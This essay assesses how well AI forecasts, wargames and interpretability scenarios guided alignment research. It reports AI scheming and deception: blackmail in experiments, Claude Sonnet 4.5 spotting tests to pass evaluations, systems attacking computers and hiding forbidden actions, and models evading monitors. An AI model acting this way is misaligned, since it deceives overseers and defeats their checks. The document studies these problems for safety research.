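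*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on facilitators' experience of 43 of these games over four years. Races to build more powerful AI repeatedly destabilized the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements, but these then came under strain. Cybersecurity was also important in many games, and unexpected crises could change the course of events.

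The AI Futures Project has its own tabletop exercise, with roles such as the US president, the head of a leading AI company and the AI systems themselves. The group drew on about 25 of these exercises when it wrote AI 2027. Because the exercises were a source of ideas for the scenario, their resemblance to it is not independent support for it.

A pattern that recurs over 43 games is more informative than a result from a single game. However, the people who reported the patterns in Intelligence Rising also designed and ran it, and similar rules may push different groups towards similar results. For example, players will probably race if the rules reward whoever gets powerful AI first.

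Running more games would show more precisely how often players make a given choice. Suppose the company's team switches off its monitor in 7 games out of 10. The 95% confidence interval for how often players would do this runs from about 35% to 93%. If they do it in 30 games out of 43, it runs from about 55% to just over 80%. Neither range accounts for the possibility that real managers would behave differently from players. Repeating the same game can't reduce that uncertainty, though a second group of designers could create their own game and see whether players still switched off the monitor.

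Like scenario scrutiny, role-play is better suited to testing whether alignment research would be adopted than whether it would succeed. If interpretability prevents a catastrophe in a game, that is because a designer's rule, a dice roll or the person playing the AIs allowed it to work.

Language models can now play these roles, which would make repeating a game much cheaper. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a typical game for the US government costs between hundreds of thousands and millions of dollars. But models may not play as people would. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts in hard-to-predict ways, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

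Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than a hundred national security experts in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses broadly agreed with the experts', but differed significantly on particular actions and could be more aggressive. The models in both studies are several generations old, so current ones may be more or less aggressive. A thousand games played by copies of one model would still be much closer to one team's opinion than to a thousand independent opinions.

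A language model might be a better choice than a person to play the AI. It could at least show some tactics that a real system might try against a monitor. But a model that recognises the exercise as a game may be acting as a character in a story would, whether it behaves well or badly.

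## How accurate have scenarios about AI been?

AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, includes many specific dates and numbers, and the first of those dates have passed. Its accuracy so far matters for assessing an alignment agenda because an agenda's value depends on which future occurs.

### AI 2027 and its first year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from the unreliable AI agents of mid-2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. The writers worked forward one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. More than 100 people gave them feedback. In the first ending they finished, the race to build stronger AI continues. They then added a more hopeful branch in which the race slows down. They aimed for predictive accuracy, whereas *AI 2040* recommends a plan.

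A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the writers' most likely single year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median can fall well after the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but AGI has a 75% chance of arriving after that, and the median falls in 2029. A funder who planned around the title alone might reject an agenda that could produce results in 2028.

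In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with what happened. They gave each quantitative prediction a multiplier, where 1 means that events kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. As a rough example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. Valuations reached $500 billion in June 2025 in the scenario, and OpenAI's was at that level in October. The rise took about two and a half months in the scenario and about six in reality, so the multiplier is a little over 0.4.

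| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure depends on their decision to group the predictions into categories before averaging, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. If those seven averaged exactly 100%, the other eight averaged about 53%. Grouping seems reasonable, both because Lifland and Kokotajlo are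 mainly unsure what a given amount of computing power can achieve and because it gave them a lower score than averaging the predictions individually.

The choice of average moves the projected arrival of superintelligence by almost a year and a half. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By the same arithmetic, superintelligence would arrive around July 2028 at 84% and around the end of 2029 at 58%. An agenda that needs until early 2029 would be in time at 58% but not at 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moves their own estimate for the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

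Even on a single measure, a forecast's accuracy can depend on which version of the forecast is checked. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the graph they originally shared, which contained an error.

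In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75% on preliminary data, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at roughly 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the type of average. Part of the change may come from the method, because the group dropped some old predictions. The dropped predictions included the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where SWE-bench had been one of the clearest misses, but also the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly done well, so the net effect isn't obvious. Among other misses, the group reported that China doesn't seem to have merged its AI projects into a national effort and that the leading companies' security is probably weaker than in the scenario. The largest error concerned public attention to AI, at least as measured by one survey. By late November the AI Futures Project had not published a newer grading.

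### Other graders, other verdicts

Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote AI 2027, so they were grading their own forecast. The blog Second Thoughts argued that the most important part of the forecast is "uplift", or how much AI speeds up AI research, and said the group had graded this part at only 17%. Both men replied in the comments, where Kokotajlo said that uplift had grown at about the expected rate, but from a lower starting point than they had assumed.

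A hypothetical example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a scenario predicted that uplift would rise from 20% to 50%, and it ended at 25%. Measured from the assumed start, uplift rose by 5 of the predicted 30 points, or 17%. If it really started at 3%, it rose by 22 points, nearly three-quarters of the predicted gain. In that case, the low grade reflects AI falling short of the predicted level, but it is poor evidence about how fast AI is improving.

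Outsiders have judged the scenario more favourably. In autumn 2025 *Checking in on AI-2027* put progress about one month behind the scenario, and counted every prediction for August as essentially realised by the end of September. A one-month lag over the half-year since publication means progress ran at about 83% of the predicted pace. The count of realised predictions also overlooked SWE-bench, where the best score was still only 81% in December. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast and was its most cautious contributor, had found the scenario far-fetched, but a year later it described many of the scenario's specific predictions as "scarily close to our reality".

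An independent tracker divides AI 2027 into 53 predictions. In spring 2026 it listed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as too early to test. The success rate is 51% across all 53 predictions and 87% across the 31 with a clear verdict, so the same tally can support either a favorable or an unfavorable assessment of the scenario.

### Two earlier scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which described each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions for the first three years. By its yearly counts, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. (The printed totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) The share that was completely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for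 2024. The grader spent about an hour and mostly used intuition, so the exact percentages mean little. But a decline is what one would expect as predictions reach further ahead, and it is a problem for anyone using a scenario to judge a ten-year research programme.

The grader also had the impression that technical claims held up better than claims about society. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of the errors. The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024 as predicted, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025, and the expected rise in AI propaganda did not happen.

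A researcher considering chain-of-thought monitoring in 2021 would have been interested in the essay's prediction for 2024, which was that AI systems would write notes to themselves as they worked, but would easily get distracted and end up producing gibberish. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which did much better. The essay was right that models would reason in text, which is the condition chain-of-thought monitoring most needs, but it was too pessimistic about how well this would work.

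In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", an essay that called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. According to *How did Leopold do*, an evaluation from March 2026, the essay's clearest miss was its forecast of AI revenue. Aschenbrenner had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the best available figure was $60 billion. A reader objected that an error of less than a factor of two wasn't so bad with months still to go, and the evaluator agreed that the rating seemed harsh.

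Another commenter rated three of Aschenbrenner's predictions as on track, two as still open and one as wrong. The wrong one was that open-source AI would fade, when the best open models were only about three to six months behind the frontier. This error matters more for alignment than the one about revenue, because a company can run a monitor on its own systems but can't make everyone who downloads a model do the same.

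### How other forecasters did

A scenario's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult its predictions were. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast developments in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction.

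The forecasters' median predictions were almost exactly right on two benchmarks. They expected AI to score 40% on very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. On machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is the level of human experts, they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were less accurate on cybersecurity tasks, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%, and on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance to an increase in OpenAI's risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which happened. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. AI 2027 was more accurate on revenue but also overestimated public concern.

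Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the year ahead about as well as those who expected them later. The 2025 results are therefore weak evidence about whose longer-term view is correct.

Over a longer period, nearly everyone underestimated AI progress. Todd compared several groups of forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Some of the largest errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of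 the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027.

AI companies' revenue exceeded even the boldest scenario's forecast. In AI 2027, the largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026. By then, Anthropic's was about $65 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. The prediction that had been Aschenbrenner's clearest miss therefore came true within four months if it was about the whole industry, but was still wrong if it was about one company.

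Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts. That is probably fair, but forecasters who predicted fast progress will look best after a period of it, whether or not they understood its causes. Suppose 20 people each pick a growth rate at random and use it to predict ten benchmarks. Because benchmark scores tend to rise together, anyone who picked a high rate will do well on most of the ten if progress is fast, so ten correct predictions may be little better evidence of understanding than one.

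### Scenarios that no event could contradict

For its 2023 AI scenarios, the UK Government Office for Science chose five uncertainties about AI and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Analysts removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The office published these in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026 because AI abilities, investment and geopolitics had changed so much. The new set has much the same uncertainties, though it now separates labour displacement from adoption, but its evidence is completely rewritten.

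The office doesn't estimate how likely each new scenario is, and it expects the real future to contain elements of all of them, so no event could prove the set wrong. This may not matter to a department that only wants to find weak points in a policy. But scenarios for 2030 that needed replacing after three years are a poor basis for judging an agenda that will take ten years.

Scenarios of this kind are also difficult to use for alignment because each one already includes an assumption about how well efforts to control AI have gone. In Augmented Growth, one of the new scenarios, international standards keep AI systems mostly secure, while in Take-Off, another new scenario, misaligned systems pose severe risks. An assessor who wants to know what an agenda would add has to remove the scenario's assumption first.

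In RAND's review of AGI forecasting, which language models mostly drafted under human direction, Sarma and colleagues find that too few forecasts have resolved for anyone to check calibration. They call for outsiders to test influential models, and for forecasting institutions that are independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Forecasts also depend heavily on definitions. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

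Individual forecasts can also change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An agenda expected to deliver at the start of 2029 would have gone from delivering before the median date to delivering after it, without any change in the research.

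Sarma and colleagues advise planners to stop arguing over exact probabilities and prepare for futures that are plausible, consequential and demanding. They also want planners to decide in advance which developments would make them drop their longer timelines, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. This is good advice for a government that can prepare for several emergencies at once, but a funder with a fixed budget still has to judge how likely each future is.

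### Which alignment problems appeared, and which methods worked

Nearly all the predictions that graders have scored are about capabilities, revenue or computing power. The case for chain-of-thought monitoring depends on other facts, such as whether models hide their plans, whether companies run monitors, and whether the monitors catch anything that matters.

Lifland and Kokotajlo commented on AI 2027's passages about alignment in 2025 but didn't give them multipliers. They judged the account of how companies train models to follow a written specification to be accurate but easy to get right, because it was already true when they published. In the scenario, ordinary use also produced no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. They mention the "MechaHitler" episode involving xAI's chatbot Grok as a possible counterexample, but aren't sure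 how far it counts, because users had prompted some of the behaviour. One reader pointed out in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

Claims that a model isn't deceiving anyone have the same weakness. Kokotajlo's earlier essay predicted that AI systems in 2024 wouldn't cleverly deceive people, so there would be no obvious warnings. A grader who finds no warnings can't tell whether the systems were honest or had successfully deceived people.

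*AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026), an informal web article, tries to check alignment problems against the scenario's dates and concludes that scheming arrived more than 18 months early. In the scenario, an AI starts to scheme against its developers in September 2027, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had already resorted to blackmail in 84–96% of runs in controlled experiments.

This comparison is misleading. The AI of September 2027 is superhuman and actually schemes, while the experiments put a much weaker model in an artificial situation. AI 2027 describes similar experiments in late 2025, a few "rigged demos" in which a model lies to get better ratings. Compared with that passage, the blackmail results came roughly on time but were more dramatic. The article's rows also cover only problems, not whether any method for preventing them worked. In its 2025 passages, AI 2027 comes closest to assessing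 such methods when it says that interpretability was not yet advanced enough to show whether a model is really honest.

A good record of forecasting AI capabilities should add only a little to scenario writers' credibility on alignment. Suppose two people both expect AI to advance at 80% of AI 2027's pace. One thinks monitors will catch most sabotage, and the other thinks models will learn to evade them. Benchmark and revenue figures fit both views equally well, so they can't help a funder decide between them.

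They may not help much in estimating the probability of the sudden speed-up either, and the choice between agendas A and B depended on that probability. Second Thoughts argued that people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who expect complications make similar predictions until very powerful AI exists. Lifland disagreed and thinks useful evidence will come sooner, though it will need careful interpretation. One reader described AI 2027 as two stories, with fairly normal progress until early 2027 and then a massive discontinuity, and objected that the first doesn't imply the second. The graders have so far assessed only the predictions in the first story.

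AI 2027 put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in the first year the real gap was two months at most. This matters for alignment agendas that rely on monitoring. If a monitor flags signs of sabotage, a company with a six-month lead can delay a launch for several weeks and still be first, but a company with a two-week lead can't. Supporters of monitoring who assumed the leader would have time to spare should now put a lower probability on the adoption step.

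## Did the scenarios written for interpretability research hold up?

People who graded AI 2027 could score its claims about computing power and revenue, but not whether any alignment method would work. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, allows a more direct check because its supporters wrote down in 2022 what they hoped to achieve and what might stop them. Introducing a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

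### Murphy's seven scenarios

In May 2022 Evan Murphy asked whether interpretability could help with the hardest part of alignment. Murphy took four criteria from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI:

- Outer alignment: people would like the result if the model really pursued the objective it is trained on.
- Inner alignment: training produces a model that really does pursue that objective.
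- Training competitiveness: a developer with a reasonable lead can afford the method without losing that lead.
- Performance competitiveness: the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

Murphy considered inner alignment the hardest part of alignment. None of the 11 proposals could achieve it with any confidence using the technology of the time, and all of them needed some way to look inside the model. This was a sensible reason to study interpretability, though it relied heavily on one person's list of proposals.

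Murphy then described seven best cases, following Karnofsky's advice, and ordered them roughly from the most ambitious to the most attainable. The table gives the main conditions each one needed and where it was weakest on the four criteria.

| What researchers could do | What else had to be true | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully understand any neural network in a reasonably short time | AI can do most of the work, and the tools carry over between kinds of network | Running the tools may take a lot of computing power |
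| 2. Tell whether a model is pursuing a goal of its own, and read the goal exactly | Advanced AIs have definite goals in a place researchers can find, and developers can train a model whose goal is acceptable | Developers may train and discard one expensive model after another |
| 3. Tell every time a model lies | Models have coherent beliefs and act on them, and signs of lying in weak models also appear in strong ones | An honest model may still refuse to answer, and the method may not extend to agents |
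| 4. Verify that a model cares only about the current step or episode of training | A model this short-sighted has no reason to plan a deception | Short-sighted models may be less useful |
| 5. Find a model's beliefs about what it has observed | Researchers search the right set of beliefs, neither too narrow nor too broad | Training becomes more complicated and costly |
| 6. Detect whether a model is modelling people | A model can understand the world without understanding people | Developers would have to confine the AI to science and engineering |
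| 7. Find what a model believes about the difference between training and real use | A deceptive model relies on that difference, and doesn't just misbehave at random | Either training costs more or developers can use the model in fewer places |

The last scenario shows how Murphy applied the criteria. A model with bad aims might behave well in training and wait to act on them until its developer releases it. If researchers could find out how the model tells training from release, they could use it only in settings that look like training, or train it until it no longer expected any difference. Either would remove its reason to wait, a large gain in inner alignment, although the model might still have learned a slightly wrong goal. The benefit for outer alignment is indirect, because the interpretability tool makes other proposals safer to use. The first option limits where the model can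 work but adds nothing to the cost of training, while the second adds to that cost without limiting the model's use.

Most of the seven scenarios were assessed as having a strong effect on inner alignment, indirect benefits for outer alignment and performance, and mixed effects on the cost of training.

Murphy acknowledged several obstacles. Models might learn to disguise their internal activity. Networks often seem to use one neuron for several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons hard to interpret. Cryptographers had shown in 2022 that someone can plant a flaw in certain networks that no efficient inspection will find. Murphy also conceded that the most promising scenarios needed near-perfect versions of techniques that researchers had barely begun to develop.

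The analysis gave no probabilities and didn't compare interpretability with other agendas, and Murphy listed both as work still to do. It also didn't consider partial success. Murphy worried that a lie detector with 99% accuracy might not be good enough, but that depends on how people use it. Suppose a model makes a million statements, of which 100 are lies, and the detector classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It catches 99 lies and wrongly flags 9,999 honest statements, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Nobody could shut the model down at every alarm, and one lie still gets through. But the detector cuts the statements that need a closer look from a million to about 10,000, which may be very useful if a second check takes little effort.

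### Nanda's list and its ratings

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda wrote earlier in 2022 while working at Anthropic, gives about twenty reasons for doing this research. Nanda wrote the list in one to three hours. The reasons range from working out why a model misbehaves to helping rival developers trust each other's systems. Many of them require far less from interpretability than Murphy's scenarios did. For example, researchers might be able to find some deception by looking at only parts of a model.

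A small discussion group rated each reason out of ten. It rated speeding up other alignment research highest, followed by checking a model for deception and checking a finished model more generally. The three lowest-rated reasons were learning from an AI's knowledge without ever deploying it, better regulation, and cooperation between developers. Nanda warned readers not to take the ratings seriously. He also opened a spreadsheet for other people's scores. When Murphy looked at it, getting models to reveal what they know averaged 4.0, but from only three votes.

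The group disagreed about when to use the tools. Nanda favoured inspecting a model after training. He reasoned that the model would then get no feedback on how its thoughts look from the inside, so even a very good deceiver might not know how to hide them. He expected that using the tools during training would teach the model to get around them. Others preferred to use them during training, hoping to steer it away from deceptive models before any became sophisticated.

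Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave another argument against relying on inspection after training. If the model is fine, the developer could have skipped the inspection. If it is dangerous, the developer doesn't release it, but a less careful company builds something similar and causes the disaster instead. This is a good use of a scenario, because it shows how an inspection can succeed without preventing the harm. Inspection could still help, since a developer with time to spare could fix the model, and the findings might persuade other companies to stop. Shah later wrote that he had undersold inspection, because rivals may race less hard against a company they know to be careful.

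### Segerie's objections and the replies

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (August 2023) went through Nanda's list and rejected most of it. His broadest objection was that whatever people want to achieve with interpretability, they can probably achieve better without it. Researchers usually discovered odd behaviour by testing a model and only afterwards looked inside to explain it. Segerie thought that if DeepMind announced it had caught a model deceiving people, ordinary prompting would probably have played a large part in catching it.

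Segerie was especially doubtful that interpretability could find deception. Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, and only the top two offered a way to combat deception. Segerie judged that the field had reached level two and already had negative results at level four. He also rejected the idea of listing everything a network represents and checking the list for danger, because a part that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising guns. A model may also have no plan to deceive until it gets an opportunity, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle.

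Segerie also thought that interpretability research might do harm by giving people a false sense of control or by helping companies build more capable models. He thought it attracted too many beginners. At the end of one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 projects were about interpretability.

In one reply, Richard Ngo objected to the whole style of argument, on the grounds that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. This is a fair defence of basic science, but it applies to almost any basic science, so it can't help a funder choose. Ngo did agree that too many junior researchers were probably doing interpretability work.

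Ryan Greenblatt conceded more, because he thought that working upwards from neurons and circuits would be useful only if it achieved very ambitious goals. He estimated that a good enough explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would run to at least 200,000 pages. He saw a clearer use for methods that start from a high-level question about the model. Shah defended DeepMind's work as a way to create new abilities that other alignment methods could use, such as finding out why a model had done something alarming. He said that he didn't usually try hard to reason backwards from such uses to current research.

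### Google DeepMind changes direction

By 2025 Nanda, then at Google DeepMind, had become much less hopeful. He argued in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that the tools' inherent errors rule out very confident conclusions, even if models don't try to hide their thoughts. He still wanted to use the tools as one safeguard among several. AI 2027 had been similarly cautious about what interpretability could show by late 2025.

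On 1 December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives two main reasons. The team was disappointed by progress towards full understanding, and models now showed behaviour worth studying directly, such as scheming or recognising tests. Most existing techniques struggled with that behaviour because it involved large models that reason at length and act over many steps.

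Much of the disappointment came from sparse autoencoders, which the team worked on for much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item will mean something to a person. The team mostly measured how accurately the reconstruction matched the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate the reconstruction had to be to be useful.

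The researchers learned more when they applied sparse autoencoders to a practical task. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few dictionary items would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. Sparse autoencoders did help them discover things they hadn't thought to look for, including signs that a model distinguishes people and places it knows facts about from those it doesn't. They concluded that sparse autoencoders were useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

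Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a similar loss of confidence across the field by 2024–25. Different teams mapped the same AI and got different results. An item researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

The team now starts by choosing a step towards safe AGI, then looks for a task on current models that would show progress towards it. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting the model and reading its written reasoning, and develops new ones only if those fail. This is a substantial concession to Segerie, but Nanda and colleagues don't say that full understanding is impossible. They describe pursuing it as one bet among several.

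### What happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. A model that does this scores 0% whether or not it would behave well elsewhere, so the result was almost worthless as evidence.

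Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a technique called steering. Researchers record the model's internal activity on two prompts that differ in whether the situation looks like a test, then subtract one record from the other to get a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". They then subtract that direction from the model's activity while it works. With its awareness of tests partly suppressed, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

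The 8% isn't a reliable estimate of how the model behaves in real use. It could be too low, because steering only partly suppressed the awareness. It could also be too high, because steering may have disturbed the model in other ways and caused misbehaviour that wouldn't otherwise occur. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this work. But the researchers had good reason to distrust the 0%, and they could use interpretability to investigate when the usual tests no longer worked.

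The case is close to Murphy's seventh scenario, which also involved a model that can tell when its behaviour counts. Murphy imagined a reliable tool, but Lindsey's team got a useful result from a crude one, with very little understanding of the model. Anthropic then released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the case is evidence of better measurement, but not yet of prevented harm.

### Anthropic's changed priorities

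Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its main focus, a long-term plan to explain networks completely. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think. It did so partly because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The team now helps investigate such incidents, often by working out what the model was "thinking" at the time.

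Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new interpretability tool, an improved "lens" for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. In their tests, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, but they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

Two leading teams have therefore made similar changes. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be, because the researchers read each other's work and DeepMind's main example came from Anthropic.

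The table compares the main conditions from 2022–23 with the position in December 2026.

| Condition | What people expected | What has happened | Can anyone judge it yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI grows out of present deep learning | Murphy assumed this | True of the leading models so far | Yes, so far |
| Researchers can fully understand any network | Murphy's most ambitious hope | Still far out of reach, according to DeepMind's team | No, since later work may succeed |
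| Researchers can read a model's goal | Murphy hoped for exact readings | Researchers have extracted a goal that colleagues had deliberately planted | Only for planted goals |
| Lie detection is nearly perfect and carries over to stronger models | Murphy thought this possible but far from guaranteed | Nanda expects no very confident conclusions about deception | Not for stronger models |
| AIs that don't plan ahead, or don't model people, can compete | Murphy was hopeful about the first | Companies train models on human writing and build agents for long tasks | Partly, since an agent may still care only about its current task |
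| Researchers can find how a model tells tests from real use | Murphy put this near the attainable end | A rough version worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, for the rough version |
| Simpler methods can't do the same job | Segerie expected that they usually could | Sparse autoencoders often did no better, but steering helped when ordinary tests failed | Yes, one task at a time |
| Models don't learn to hide from the tools | Murphy and Segerie both feared they would | Successful hiding would leave little evidence | No |
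| Developers use the tools | Nanda hoped this would become normal | Anthropic uses them to check models and investigate incidents | Partly |

The table omits Murphy's choice of inner alignment as the hardest problem because people still disagree about how to interpret the evidence. Hubinger, whose criteria Murphy used, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are pretty well aligned. As the title indicates, he doesn't think this settles the matter for stronger systems.

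### What the scenarios missed

Murphy's scenarios all involve finding a model's goals, beliefs or lies in its internal activity. None covers what interpretability would add if models wrote down their reasoning in ordinary language. The idea was known in 2022, and one of Murphy's own footnotes mentions a project to train AI on written-out thoughts. But an analysis of a single agenda can easily leave out another approach that might do the same job with less effort.

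Segerie did consider it. He put about 60% on the "translucent thoughts" hypotheses, a set of claims that the first human-level AIs will do much of their important reasoning in text that people can mostly follow. Fabien Roger, who had proposed them, gave 20%. Segerie concluded that interpretability wasn't urgent, because reading this text would be much easier than reading neurons. When reasoning models arrived a year later, his judgment looked very good.

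Monitoring a model's written reasoning looks less promising now. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey gives this as a reason to work more urgently on tools that read a model's internal activity.

The value of one agenda can therefore depend heavily on what happens to another. Suppose a text monitor catches 80% of a model's harmful plans if its reasoning is readable and 10% if it isn't, while an internal monitor independently catches 50% either way. The internal monitor then catches another 10% of the plans if the reasoning is readable (half of the 20% that the text monitor misses) and another 45% if it isn't. If the chance of readable reasoning is 80%, the expected gain from adding the internal monitor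 is 17 percentage points. If the chance falls to 40%, the gain rises to 31 points, although the internal monitor hasn't improved. A funder who read only Murphy's scenarios would have had no reason to watch for this effect.

The scenarios also included little about investigating incidents after they happen. Nanda's list came closer, because its top-rated reason included analysing a model to see why it gives misaligned answers. Shah's reply to Segerie described almost exactly what Lindsey's team now does.

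Greenblatt's prediction also held up well, because steering starts from a high-level question about the model and doesn't need a detailed account of its circuits. Murphy had asked whether partial versions of the scenarios would be enough, but left the question for later. The best-documented success so far is a partial version of one of the scenarios.

### Did anyone choose better because of them?

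Many people seem to have chosen interpretability first and looked for a theory of impact afterwards. Nanda was already an interpretability researcher when he compiled his list, which includes the question of whether the field needs a theory of impact at all. *Impact stories for model internals* describes a 2023 workshop where many participants were already excited about this research, and the organiser wanted an exercise to help them work out what they were aiming for and why.

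Starting from curiosity isn't necessarily a mistake. The people who developed the steering technique had spent years learning to work with the insides of models, and they might never have acquired those skills if they had insisted on a convincing theory of impact first. But a list of benefits written after choosing a research subject isn't a fair test of that choice, because someone who has decided to study neural networks can think of twenty possible benefits and could probably do the same for several other subjects.

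*How interpretability can be impactful*, from July 2022, uses a more demanding format. It discusses what each path to impact would require of the tools, including how reliable and how cheap they would have to be, as well as possible harm. A funder could have turned those requirements into tests and learned something when a technique failed one.

The ratings of the uses on Nanda's list look fairly good in hindsight, since the successes that DeepMind's team describes don't come from the three lowest-rated uses. But people work on what they think is promising, so the highly rated uses probably received more effort. Separating good judgement from extra effort would have required funding a few of the low-rated uses as well.

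DeepMind's researchers changed direction mainly because of experiments. They write that without tasks to test sparse autoencoders on, they would have struggled to reach their conclusion with any confidence. Their new method still uses theories of impact. They begin a focused project with an account of how the work could help and use it to choose the test. A theory used this way only has to lead to a worthwhile experiment, which is much easier than predicting what the whole agenda will achieve.

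*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that choosing tests this way is risky, because researchers who have to beat simple methods on today's tasks will keep whatever scores well and drop work that would have led to understanding. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability, so a mistake could affect a good part of the field. DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility of AGI within two to five. These priorities depend on a judgement about when AGI will arrive, and a funder who expects it much later could reasonably put more money into research aimed at full understanding.

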